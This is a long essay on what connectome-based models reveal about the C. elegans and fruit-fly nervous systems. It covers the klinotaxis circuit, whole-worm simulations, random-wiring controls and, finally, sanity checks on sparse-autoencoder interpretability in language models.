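Some descriptions do hold across the different circuits. Izquierdo, Williams and Beer (2015), in *Information flow through a model of the C. elegans klinotaxis circuit*, measured how much information each neuron's activity carried about a change in salt at each moment. The pattern was remarkably consistent across the successful circuits. Typically one AIY neuron carried much more information than the other, while the two AIZ neurons carried similar amounts because of their gap junction. But part of this consistency may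 come from the measure itself, which ignores signs. In the example with tanh, the middle unit carries the same information about *x* whether its activity is 0.76 or −0.76. So the analysis may correctly identify where the information goes in the worm without showing whether a given neuron becomes more or less active.

### Tests in living worms

Izquierdo and Beer offered their circuits as hypotheses and listed experiments that could distinguish between them, such as killing the left and right AIY neurons separately. According to Izquierdo and colleagues, biologists have since used lasers, light and calcium imaging to confirm that the circuit's neurons are necessary, that ASE responds fast enough to follow individual head swings, and that the left and right sides of the circuit work differently. The last result was a success for the model, because the asymmetry had first appeared in the evolved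 circuits.

Recordings from AIZ have since settled the question raised by the table. When salt falls, AIZ becomes active together with ASER, as in the second circuit. Because the connection from AIY to AIZ is inhibitory, Hironaka and Sumi infer that the connection from ASER to AIY must be inhibitory too. This inference assumes that the signal follows the same route as in the model.

In the model, salt signals can reach the motor neurons only through the two AIY neurons, but it is unclear whether this is true of the worm. In their reply to reviewers, Hironaka and Sumi discuss an experiment in which killing AIY did not have the expected effect on overall performance. They argue that the chemotaxis index may be too coarse to register the damage, and that ASE has many synapses onto AIY. This is possible, but the worm may also have other routes. Izquierdo and Beer found that keeping the single-contact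 connections would add 13 neurons to the circuit. Kim, Florman and colleagues (2025), in *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics*, consider it unresolved how such partial circuits relate to the full nervous system.

The sign of a connection may not even stay the same within one worm. Well-fed worms that grew up at a lower salt level than the one on the test dish steer away from salt. Hironaka and Sumi reproduced this by changing the connections from ASER to AIY from inhibitory to excitatory and leaving the rest of the circuit alone. (The two circuits in the table could differ in this sign and still both seek salt because their other numbers differed as well.)

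They suggest that a worm's experience changes how much glutamate ASER releases at rest, and that AIY has both excitatory and inhibitory receptors, which respond to different amounts of glutamate. Biologists have found this kind of switch between excitation and inhibition where ASER connects to another interneuron, AIB, but at AIY it is still a hypothesis. If it is right, even a connectome that labelled every connection as excitatory or inhibitory would describe the worm only under certain conditions.

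### How many neurons one would have to record

One recording of AIZ was enough to reject one of the two circuits. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) used pairs of simulated networks to find out how many recordings it takes in general. In each pair, a "teacher" network stood in for the animal. A "student" network had the same connections but was not given the teacher's values for properties of individual neurons, such as their biases and their gains (how strongly they respond to input). Beiran and Litwin-Kumar trained the student to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the others.

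In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, an earlier talk on the theory, Beiran reported that the connections alone often failed to determine a network's activity, even when the network had to perform a specific task. But once a student with the teacher's connections had matched a small number of recorded neurons, it could predict the unrecorded ones well above chance. Students without those connections could not do this.

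The number of neurons they needed to record depended on the dimensionality of the teacher's activity, not its number of neurons. For example, if the activity of 300 neurons is always some mixture of five shared patterns, it has five dimensions. A much larger network with five such patterns would require recording about as many neurons. The theory also estimates which neurons would be most useful to record next.

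Beiran and Litwin-Kumar tested the method on teacher networks with two real wiring diagrams, one from a circuit for movement in fly larvae and the other from a circuit for sense of direction in adult flies. Modelling the worm would be harder than fitting their student networks, because the signs and strengths of the worm's connections are also uncertain. Modellers have nonetheless begun fitting connectome models to recordings from living worms.

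Sometimes we can predict much about neural activity from a wiring diagram and a task, without recordings. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) combined the fly's visual wiring with the task of detecting motion and predicted how neurons respond. They found that this approach is more likely to work when each neuron connects to few others. It is hard to tell in advance whether a given circuit will be more like the fly's visual system or like klinotaxis, where the same wiring and task gave opposite predictions for AIZ.

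### Rival explanations of a fully known network

Researchers already have every weight in an artificial network, so there is nothing left to record. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this leaves a single correct explanation, using networks small enough for a computer to check a huge number of possible explanations.

For their first example, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, a logical operation that gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". They asked which of these the network used, and where.

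They searched in two directions. In the first, they looked for circuits within the network that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed, and found 85. They then tried to label every neuron in each circuit with a logical operation consistent with its activity. On average, there were about 536 ways to label a circuit, or 45,543 in total.

The same neuron could have more than one label. Suppose its activity is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.8 when one of them is 1 and 2.0 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count any activity above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we count only activity above 1.5. Either label may be compatible with some labelling of the neurons after it.

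They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that could be carrying out its steps. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' activity with their activity on a different input, and checked whether the network's output changed as the algorithm's would. They tried two algorithms for XOR. Both passed perfectly, and together they could be matched to the network in 159 ways.

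As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one such circuit. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, up to about four operations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

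These counts probably exaggerate the number of substantially different explanations, since many of the circuits presumably overlap and some may differ only by a connection that hardly matters. The test for circuits is also lenient, because it shows only that a circuit can do the job when everything else is removed, not that the intact network relies on it. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, choosing the smallest circuit did not leave a unique answer. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out as well. They also caution that language models may differ from such tiny networks, though they think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

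The worm and the XOR network present different problems, although people may say of both that the explanation is not unique. With the worm, researchers don't know which mechanism is present. In a given worm at a given time, ASER either excites or inhibits AIY, so at most one of the two circuits in the table can be correct on this point. Training can create similar variety among artificial networks. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found that networks trained on one task developed different internal structures depending on their starting values. But anyone who has a particular network can examine its internal structure directly, so this uncertainty need not last.

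People can agree on every weight in the XOR network and still disagree about how to summarise them. (Researchers have also proposed rival algorithms for networks that do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock.) Some of these disagreements are substantive, because the explanations predict different results when a particular neuron or connection is changed. In an artificial network, researchers can make that change and reject at least one of the explanations. If two explanations predict the same result for every possible intervention, researchers can choose the more convenient one, as physicists do with equivalent formulations of mechanics. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who mainly wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. They would still need to know that their explanation holds for the inputs and interventions they care about,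 and a perfect score on the four possible inputs to XOR is little evidence of that for a larger network.

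## Building the whole worm in a computer: OpenWorm and BAAIWorm

The salt-steering model has ten neurons and a single point for a body, and its crawling rhythm comes from outside. Other modellers have tried to simulate the whole worm, with most or all of its neurons, its muscles and the liquid or gel around it. If such a model had the right parts and behaved like a worm, it would be the bottom-up derivation that nobody has yet achieved. The simulations built so far can crawl, and one can also turn and back away, but the modellers had to guess or fit most of the numbers missing from the connectome.

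Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös published a biophysical model of the worm's crawling in 1991. Michael Skuhersky, who works on simulating the worm, recounts in Asterisk (2025) that two teams, one in Oregon and one in Japan, announced more ambitious models in the late 1990s, but neither made much progress. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University simulated the worm's motor circuits, and their virtual worm responded to pokes on the head but did little else. The group didn't know the electrical properties of the neurons, so they used machine learning to find values that produced the right response.

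OpenWorm, the best-known project, grew out of a tweet on 1 January 2010 in which the engineer Giovanni Idili made a New Year's resolution to simulate the worm's brain. By early 2011 he and Stephen Larson, then a graduate student in neuroscience, had assembled a team. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) wrote in *OpenWorm* that the project aimed to understand how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology.

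### OpenWorm's neurons

OpenWorm builds its model of the nervous system with c302, a program that can generate models of all the neurons or any chosen subset. The program offers several levels of detail because nobody knew how much the worm's behaviour required (Gleeson, Lung and colleagues, *c302*, 2018). At the simplest level, a neuron's voltage rises with its input and leaks back toward rest, and the neuron spikes and resets whenever the voltage crosses a threshold. Most real worm neurons do not spike. More detailed versions include ion channels, and the most detailed divide each neuron into compartments that follow its real shape.

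The positions and shapes of the neurons and the number of contacts between them come from anatomy, but most of the rest is assumed. All neurons have the same electrical properties. By default, each contact adds the same conductance, so 13 contacts make a connection 13 times as strong as one contact does. Neurons that release GABA inhibit their targets, and all other neurons excite theirs. This last rule is probably wrong in places. For example, acetylcholine appears to inhibit RIM through the receptor that stops a turning worm from reversing.

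Gleeson and colleagues demonstrated c302 on forward crawling, using the two AVB command interneurons and 37 motor neurons, 18 that excite the muscles and 19 that inhibit them. They gave every connection the same weight and chose signs they thought would produce crawling. They injected a steady current into AVB, and rhythmic pulses into the head muscles and the first excitatory motor neurons on the back and belly sides. In a real worm, a bend in one part of the body stimulates motor neurons further back. The model had no body to bend, so they added excitatory links between neighbouring motor neurons instead. In a five-second simulation, waves of muscle activity travelled from head to tail, as they do in a crawling worm.

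The model therefore received its rhythm as an input, and its makers had added the links between neighbours to pass it along. Their result suggests that the motor neurons can carry a wave if the signs are right, but it doesn't show where the worm's own rhythm comes from.

### A body made of particles

The body is a separate program called Sibernetic. Palyanov and Khayrulin (2026), in *DD001*, a design document for the project, describe a worm and its surroundings made of about 100,000 particles. Roughly half represent the fluid inside the worm, 40,000 the elastic body wall and the rest the surfaces around it. The program estimates the density at particle *i* by adding up the masses of its neighbours, with nearer ones counting for more:

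*ρ*ᵢ = Σⱼ *m*ⱼ *W*(*r*ᵢⱼ)

Here *r*ᵢⱼ is the distance between two particles and *W* is a function that falls to zero beyond a fixed radius. Where the fluid becomes too dense, pressure pushes the particles apart. Springs join the particles of the body wall, and each of the 96 muscles is a group of these springs. A spring of length *r* and resting length *L*₀ pulls with a force

*F* = *k*₀(1 + *s* *a*(*t*))(*r* − *L*₀)

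where *k*₀ is its stiffness when the muscle is relaxed, *a*(*t*) is the muscle's activation and *s* sets how much activation stiffens it. The program repeats these calculations 50,000 times for each simulated second.

The resulting movement is realistic. The simulated worm crawls at 0.13 to 0.15 millimetres per second, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for real worms, and swims at about 1.8 strokes per second, compared with about 1.7. These figures are good evidence for the simulated body and its physics but provide little evidence for the simulated nervous system, because a realistic body will swim if its muscles receive a suitable wave from any source.

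### Why progress slowed

By 2018 the two programs could run together. *OpenWorm* (Sarma, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which the modellers set the neurons' voltages by hand, c302 calculated the muscles' response, and Sibernetic moved the body. Signals went only from the neurons to the body, so the simulated worm received no sensory input from its own movements or its surroundings. Sarma and colleagues wrote that the level of detail was still "inadequate for biological research".

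Their next goal was the response to a tap, which Wicks, Roehrig and Rankin had modelled in 1996 with nine classes of neuron. This would require feedback from the body to the neurons, which Kim and colleagues still listed as unresolved in their 2025 survey of worm models.

The way the project was organised probably slowed it down. More than 90 volunteers in 16 countries contributed, with no central funding, and a task could wait months until someone with the right skills took an interest. But the volunteers had produced over eight million lines of code by 2018, so a shortage of software was not the main obstacle.

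The OpenWorm volunteers lacked measurements. Sarma and colleagues found that biologists had recorded the electrical behaviour of only a small minority of the worm's ion channels, so the volunteers had to model the others on related channels in other animals. Skuhersky explains that for decades the only way to measure such properties was to attach electrodes to individual neurons, which is feasible for about three at a time. Haspel and colleagues conclude that "data was the limiting factor all along".

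David Dalrymple's Nemaload, an early project at MIT, planned to collect the data by stimulating neurons in living worms with light thousands of times and recording the effects. In 2011 Dalrymple wrote that he would be extremely surprised if simulating the worm were still an open problem in 2020. He abandoned the project in 2012. In Skuhersky's view, the necessary tools at that time either did not exist or were not ready for practical use.

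More computing power would not have made up for this. Rosen, Gaurav and Yi (2026), in *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, put models generated by c302, including one with all 302 neurons, on a chip designed to imitate nervous systems. The models ran 514 to 1,211 times as fast as on conventional hardware. That speed would help in searching through many possible settings, but the models still consisted of simple spiking neurons connected according to c302's assumptions.

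### BAAIWorm

In December 2024 Lei Ma's team at Peking University published BAAIWorm, named after the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, in *Nature Computational Science*. It has the feedback that OpenWorm lacked. The neurons move the body through a food gradient, and the resulting change in food concentration around the worm alters the neurons' activity.

The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes how the team divided each neuron into compartments for its cell body and branches, and placed synapses and gap junctions on the branches. Because nobody had measured the strengths of the connections, the team repeatedly adjusted the weights and synaptic delays until the model matched electrical properties observed in real worms. The Center describes the result as a simulation of the entire 302-neuron nervous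 system, but *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me*, a critical essay by a neuroscientist who has studied the worm, points out that the team's paper models only 136 of the neurons.

The body is a mesh of 3,341 tetrahedra with 96 muscles. Ma's team calculated thrust and drag at the body's surface instead of simulating the surrounding fluid. Palyanov and Khayrulin consider this a valid approximation for such a small, slow animal. The approximation lets the body simulation run in real time, far faster than Sibernetic, but leaves out the pressure of the fluid inside the worm.

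The simulated worm moves forward in a zigzag. The program calculates this path from the feedback loop between the neurons, the body and the food gradient. Nobody specified it step by step, so it is emergent in the weak sense. But the path is only modest evidence that the fitted weights resemble the real worm's, because widely different weights produced nearly the same path in the salt-steering searches, and BAAIWorm has many more weights to fit.

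Ma's team also altered synaptic connections in the model, which changed both the neural control of movement and the movement itself. The model's movement therefore depends on its wiring and not only on its body. To find out whether the real worm depends on its wiring in the same way, biologists would have to make matching changes in living worms and compare the results.

The critical essay mainly complains that BAAIWorm can only zigzag forward and does not learn. Real worms also reverse, turn, sleep and remember what made them sick, and even genetically identical worms differ in how fast they move and how much they eat. Skuhersky similarly argues that learning changes both the synapses and the neurons themselves, so a model based on a fixed connectome will not behave much like the animal for long if neither can change.

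These omissions count against treating BAAIWorm as a stand-in for the animal, though an account of crawling shouldn't be rejected because it doesn't explain memory. The 2026 review *From small brains to smart machines* suggests that a simulation combining the worm's brain, body and environment could replace some time-consuming experiments on living worms. This seems reasonable only for experiments similar to those whose results the simulation has already predicted correctly.

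### A larger repertoire without fitting

Kim and colleagues took a different approach in their 2025 model, modWorm, which includes 279 of the worm's neurons and a flexible two-dimensional body. They calculated the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of contacts by a constant for that type of connection. In the basic version, they did not fit any individual neuron or connection to a behaviour.

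A steady current into certain sensory neurons, such as the tail touch neuron PLM, makes some of the model's motor neurons oscillate, so this network, unlike the c302 crawling circuit, can turn a constant input into a rhythm. Kim and colleagues report that the model crawls forward or backward when they stimulate neurons known to promote those movements, and turns or backs away when they add another stimulus while it is crawling. Removing touch neurons from the model also reproduced the results of ablations in living worms.

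They also tested the speed of the crawling rhythm. They pushed the simulated body with a travelling wave and compared its postures with those of real worms. When the wave acted on the body alone, the error was about 20% whatever the wave's period. They then worked backward from the wave to the neural activity that such bending would cause, and let the nervous system drive the body starting from that activity. With a period of about two seconds, the error fell to 4.6% for forward crawling and 3.6% for backward crawling, within the range for real worms.

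Nobody had tuned the model for that period, and it falls within the range that Palyanov and Khayrulin give for real crawling. (The salt-steering model used 4.2 seconds.) This result is better evidence for the connectome's contribution than a lifelike path from a fitted model, since the modellers had less opportunity to build the result into the model, although they did supply the wave.

The models differ in how much their makers specified and in what they can do:

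| Model | Neurons | Connection strengths | Source of the movement | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c302 crawling circuit | 39 | All equal | Injected rhythm | Waves of muscle activity |
| BAAIWorm | 136 | Fitted | Loop with a food gradient | Forward zigzag |
| modWorm, basic version | 279 | From contact counts | Steady or timed currents, or an external wave | Forward and backward crawling, turns, avoidance |

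In the basic version of modWorm, glutamate and acetylcholine are also always excitatory. Hironaka and Sumi inferred that ASER, which releases glutamate, normally inhibits AIY, so modWorm probably has the wrong sign for this connection too. The simulated worm still crawls, perhaps because crawling does not depend much on AIY. A model can evidently reproduce the broad pattern of a behaviour while being wrong about particular neurons, and someone using it to study salt steering might be badly misled. Partly for this reason, Kim and colleagues made the signs and strengths adjustable, but they count more than 50,000 possible versions of such a model, too many to survey in full.

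Modellers face a similar choice when they try to explain why worms switch between forward and backward crawling at seemingly random moments. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* reviews several earlier accounts. One attributes the switching to real randomness combined with mutual inhibition, while another reproduces the same statistics with a chaotic network that contains no randomness. Matching the statistics of the worm's behaviour therefore cannot show which account is right.

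### Measuring every neuron

Haspel and colleagues propose to replace the guesses with measurements of each neuron's input-output function, the rule that gives the neuron's activity from the recent activity of all the cells that influence it, through synapses or through chemicals released at a distance. A computer could then run the 302 functions together, connected to a simulated body. This would not require knowing every ion channel, as long as the functions captured the channels' effects.

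Recording alone will not reveal these functions. Suppose neurons A and B are always active together and neuron C becomes active just afterwards. C may be responding to A, to B or to both, and longer recordings of the same pattern won't show which. An experimenter can find out by activating A and B separately. When Haspel and colleagues tested this on simulated networks of 100 simple neurons, longer recordings improved their predictions somewhat, and artificial stimulation improved them far more.

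Leifer's laboratory has already measured many functional connections by activating one neuron at a time, but Haspel and colleagues note that this method captures only average, linear effects. Effects are linear when the response to two neurons activated together is the sum of the responses to each. The interneuron AIA responds nonlinearly, since it responds reliably only when signals from several sensory neurons agree. Researchers would therefore need to activate neurons in combination to measure such effects.

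Haspel and colleagues estimate the recording time needed as

*T* = *c*² *K* *t*₀

where *t*₀ is the time needed to measure one parameter under good conditions, *K* is the number of parameters that describe a neuron, and *c* is a penalty for inputs that tend to vary together. They take *t*₀ as 10 seconds, *K* as 10,000 and *c* as 3, which gives 9 × 10,000 × 10 = 900,000 seconds. The number of neurons does not appear because they would record all of them at once. (Their paper converts the total to 250 days, but it is 250 hours.) They could collect this much data from 90,000 worms for 10 seconds each. One automated microscope could handle about 50,000 worms a year, so the work would take it a little under two years.

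The estimate depends heavily on *K*, which nobody knows. Haspel and colleagues consider anything from 1,000 to 100,000 plausible. If *K* is 1,000, 9,000 worms would be enough, and one microscope could finish in about two months. If *K* is 100,000, the work would take 900,000 worms and 18 years on one microscope, though several microscopes could share it.

To make such numbers practical, Haspel and colleagues suggest breeding worms in which a few random neurons respond to light, then paralysing the worms and imaging ten at a time. Paralysis is a serious drawback for some purposes, such as studying the response to touch, which depends on whether the worm is crawling or turning. They would therefore use existing recordings from freely moving worms to check and refine the model. They also leave learning out of their initial goals because it takes longer than their recordings, so a successful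 model would address the criticism of BAAIWorm's narrow repertoire but not the one about learning.

Edward Boyden and Konrad Kording, who co-wrote the paper, extend the proposal in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (The Transmitter, 2025). They want researchers to stimulate and record a worm's neurons and then map the wiring and molecules of the same animal. Data from enough animals might let researchers predict what a neuron does from its molecules, which would help with brains too large to stimulate neuron by neuron. One test of the model would be to remove an ion channel from it and compare the result with a worm whose gene for that channel had been disabled.

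Boyden and Kording compare their plan to the development of the microchip, which engineers could design because physicists had worked out how its parts behave. They think neuroscience has relied too much on testing one hypothesis at a time, when there are so many possible hypotheses that nearly all are wrong. Under their plan, researchers would measure how each part responds to its inputs, which the microprocessor study that Kording co-wrote did not do.

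The idea that missing data is the main obstacle is still a hypothesis, and many of its proponents hope to collect that data. The evidence for it so far is that every whole-worm project had to guess at the same quantities. No one has yet had the measurements, so no one has tested whether a simulation that used them would succeed. A wiring diagram can also sometimes predict more than one might expect without them. Skuhersky describes Philip Shiu's model of the fruit fly's brain, with highly simplified neurons, in which activating the cells that sense sugar correctly led to activity in the cells that extend the fly's proboscis.

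A successful simulation would still need explaining. Haspel and colleagues suggest learning each neuron's input-output function with a transformer, the kind of artificial network used in language models. The simulated worm would then consist of hundreds of trained networks, whose weights would be no easier to interpret than those of other artificial networks.

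## A worm's wiring that walks a fly's body

A simulated worm can crawl even though some of its connections probably have the wrong sign, so lifelike movement is weak evidence that a model's parts work like the animal's. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues deliberately built an extreme example by connecting a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fruit fly's body. The combined model walks much like a real fly, but they call it biologically meaningless.

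### How the sphinx walks

The simulated fly has 148 sensors that measure the angles of its legs and body and how those angles are changing. Brunton and colleagues gave each of the worm's 82 sensory neurons its own random mixture of these signals. They ignored what the neurons do in a worm, so a smell neuron and a touch neuron might both receive signals about the angles of the fly's legs.

The signals then spread through a simulation of all 302 worm neurons, whose voltages vary continuously. The number of synapses in a connection determines its strength, and the sending neuron's transmitter determines its sign. An artificial network called the decoder compresses the activity of the motor neurons into 16 numbers and converts these into commands for 42 actuators, which apply turning forces to the leg joints. The legs move, the sensors measure the new angles, and the loop repeats.

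| Stage | Size | Where its numbers came from |
|---|---|---|
| Fly sensors to worm sensory neurons | 148 to 82 | Chosen at random |
| Worm nervous system | 302 neurons | Synapse counts and transmitters |
| Worm motor neurons to fly legs | 140 to 16 to 42 | Training |

Brunton and colleagues trained the decoder by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries commands and adjusts the network to make successful ones more likely. Success meant matching the recorded leg movements of real flies. They trained nothing else, so everything the model learned about walking is in the decoder.

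### What the worm's neurons contribute

The connectome supplies the decoder with many different signals that depend on where the legs have recently been. This arrangement is called reservoir computing, in which engineers leave a recurrent network (one with loops) fixed and train only a readout, which combines the network's activity into an output.

Two units are enough to show how a fixed network can be useful without having been built for the task. Suppose the readout must report the previous input, and that at each step *t* the units add the new input *u* to a fraction of their own last value:

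*A*(*t*) = *u*(*t*) + 0.5 *A*(*t* − 1)

*B*(*t*) = *u*(*t*) − 0.5 *B*(*t* − 1)

If we write both out in terms of past inputs and subtract, we get

*A*(*t*) − *B*(*t*) = *u*(*t* − 1) + 0.25 *u*(*t* − 3) + …

which is mostly the previous input. Training would therefore find readout weights near 1 and −1. If the units had used 0.4 instead of 0.5, weights near 1.25 and −1.25 would have worked about as well. The readout adapts to whatever the fixed units happen to provide.

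Brunton and colleagues think that a randomly connected network could work as well as the worm's. In their manuscript, they argue this from the model's design and report no run with a random network. The argument is plausible because the decoder could adapt to many sets of signals, but some random networks might be too sluggish or unstable to be useful. Only a test could show how often a random network would do as well.

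The names of the neurons don't help explain their activity in this model. Brunton and colleagues show the activity of several, including PLML, the left tail touch neuron, and AIYL, an interneuron in the salt-steering circuit. Both fluctuate rhythmically as the fly steps. Decades of experiments on touch would help interpret a recording of PLML in a living worm. But in the sphinx, PLML receives a random mixture of leg and body angles, so its activity follows the rhythm of the stepping.

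Ablation might not reveal the problem. Silencing PLML would change the motor neuron activity that the decoder was trained on, so the fly might well stumble, and someone might conclude that PLML was a walking neuron. Retraining the decoder without PLML would be more informative. If the fly then walked as well as before, PLML had no special role.

Models that join a connectome to a body could still be useful. Brunton and colleagues are optimistic about them, provided that modellers connect the right neurons to the right muscles and sensors and make predictions that biologists can test.

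### Worm wiring against shuffled wiring

On tasks simpler than walking, the worm's wiring has shown no general advantage over shuffled versions of it. *Random and biological network connectivity for reservoir computing* (2024) tested the connectomes of the worm and part of the fly larva's brain, with varying amounts of randomisation, on four types of task. Random networks did better at remembering.

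Churchland, de Palma Aristides and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing*, used 297 of the worm's neurons as a reservoir and fed it random numbers. They measured, among other things, its memory capacity,

MC = *r*₁² + *r*₂² + … + *r*₃₀²

where *r*_d is the correlation between the input *d* steps ago and a trained readout's reconstruction of it. A network that allowed perfect reconstruction of the last five inputs and nothing earlier would score 5. They then shuffled the connections, their signs or their strengths, and tested every version under 96 combinations of settings, such as the strength of the input.

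Versions that performed better also tended to be more sensitive to the settings, and their current activity depended more on differences between old inputs. The worm's wiring was among the less sensitive. An engineer might therefore prefer a shuffled version if they could tune the settings for one task, and the worm's wiring otherwise.

But these differences do not come from the wiring alone. Before each test, Churchland and colleagues rescaled the connections so that every network had the same spectral radius, a measure of how strongly activity is amplified as it goes around the network's loops. Suppose the worm's wiring starts with a radius of 10 and a shuffled version with 5. Bringing both to 1 means multiplying the worm's connections by 0.1 and the shuffled ones by 0.2, which doubles the shuffled connections relative to the worm's. Churchland and colleagues found that the trade-off between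 performance and sensitivity closely followed this rescaling. Their worm network was also partly random before any shuffling, because 1,864 of its 3,604 connections had no clear predicted sign and were assigned one at random.

Results for other animals are similarly mixed. According to *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026), Suárez and colleagues found that a human connectome had better memory than 1,000 rewired versions when its activity was on the border between stable and chaotic. Away from that border, the rewired versions did better, unless the comparison penalised them for using more wiring.

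Choosing the wrong control can also make the wiring look more important than it is. In *A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used BAAIWorm's 136-neuron circuit to operate a robot arm. As in the sphinx, the circuit was fixed, but they trained the stages before and after it. In four simulated tasks with noise added to the camera images, the arm still succeeded 90% to 100% of the time, while a standard transformer-based controller succeeded at most 26% of the time. The advantage disappeared when they replaced the circuit with several kinds of artificial network, including a reservoir.

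Qian and colleagues conclude that the specific circuit is responsible. The experiment suggests that something about the circuit helps, but the replacements differed from it in more than wiring. BAAIWorm's neurons have branches and many kinds of ion channel, and such neurons might resist noise however they were connected. Qian and colleagues report no test in which they rewired the circuit but kept the same neurons, which they would need to do to find out.

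### A controller that needed its wiring

In one fruit fly simulation, the wiring did matter. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, simulated 172,433 neurons from a fly's brain and nerve cord inside a simulated body, without any training. One fixed rule converted smells and approaching objects into activity in the matching sensory neurons. Another converted the activity of leg motor neurons into steps and turns, though the turns also depended on other neurons known to influence turning.

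For the control, Minnick and colleagues rewired the network while preserving each neuron's number of connections and their signs. One can do this by repeatedly swapping partners: if A connects to B and C connects to D, connect A to D and C to B instead. They also tested a network with damage to the mushroom body, a part of the fly's brain involved in learning about smells. Twenty simulated flies of each kind searched for 32 sources of odour in nine arenas with obstacles:

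| Network | Sources reached, on average |
|---|---|
| Intact | 30.25 |
| Rewired | 5.80 |
| Mushroom body damaged | 3.45 |
| None (random walk at the same speed) | 2.20 |

This comparison is much more informative than the sphinx because there is no trained decoder to compensate for the wrong wiring. The rewired network shows that it matters which neurons connect to which, and the damaged one helps to locate the part that matters. But the model gets at least one detail wrong. Stronger activity in the leg motor neurons on one side turns the simulated fly away from that side, while a real fly turns toward it.

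A shuffled network can also outperform the original simply because shuffling creates shortcuts from sensory input to movement. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, compared a fly connectome with two kinds of randomised copy in simulated evolution. In the connectome, only 0.012% of the output from the smell neurons goes directly to the groups that command movement. Randomising it raised this share to more than 10%. Average fitness over the whole run did not differ detectably, but by the last test the connectome had lower fitness than both copies.

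Park then added the shortcuts to the connectome, and its fitness rose in all ten runs. Rewiring the same boundary without creating shortcuts had almost no effect. The randomised copies had apparently outperformed the connectome because simple shortcuts suited the task. A good control should therefore change only the property that is supposed to explain the result, and that property differs from claim to claim.

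The choice of task also matters, even when researchers train the connections. In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026), networks with the fly's wiring and networks with random wiring both distinguished colours almost perfectly. On a harder visual task, the random networks scored 70% and the fly-wired ones 64%, but the random networks' wiring was much longer. A brain has to fit inside an animal, so the fly's wiring may be good for the fly without being the best for a particular task.

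### Features in untrained language models

Researchers who study language models have run a similar control on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activity **x** as a mixture of a few directions from a large collection:

**x** ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *z*ₘ**d**ₘ

Each **d** is a direction in the layer's activity, and for any piece of text most of the *z* values are zero. Researchers hope that each direction is a feature that stands for something describable, such as legal language. To check thousands of directions, they have a language model read the text that most activates each one and write a description. The model then uses the description to predict which words in other passages activate the direction. If it succeeds, the direction gets a high interpretability score.

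Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a high score means that the autoencoder has found something the language model learned. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. The randomised models could no longer predict text, but autoencoders trained on their activity often scored about as well as those trained on the original models' activity. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that kept the trained weights but replaced each word fragment's usual input with fresh noise every time it appeared.

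Random weights still preserve some structure in the text. Each word always enters the network as the same list of numbers, and the random layers transform it in the same way, so the word can leave a recognisable trace in the activity. An autoencoder can find that trace, and "active on this word" is then an accurate description. This arguably explains the little that a random network does, but it isn't evidence that the network has learned a computation.

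Heap and colleagues could detect a difference when they measured how widely each direction's activity was spread over different word fragments. They used the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the activity that falls on fragment *i*. (The choice of base 2 only sets the units.) A direction that responds to a single fragment has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In the randomised models it stayed low. Trained models may therefore contain features that random ones lack, even though the average scores do not show it.

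Earlier comparisons had been more favourable. Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues (2023) could distinguish trained from random networks by their interpretability scores, but those networks had only one layer. The gap was also larger for the smallest models in Heap and colleagues' own experiments. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from models trained on chess than from random ones. This may be because useful chess concepts match the raw input less closely than words do, so autoencoders would find fewer of them in a random network.

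Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, for example, they fixed the directions at random and trained only the part that decides when to use them. This is close to the design of the sphinx, with a trained stage attached to an arbitrary one. The randomised autoencoders did nearly as well as fully trained ones:

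| Test | Randomised | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a known concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact in the model's answer | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last result is the most worrying, because researchers often treat a successful intervention as better evidence than a description. In one version, however, the directions were not completely random. Training could move them up to 37 degrees from their starting positions (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8), and that movement could have added useful information.

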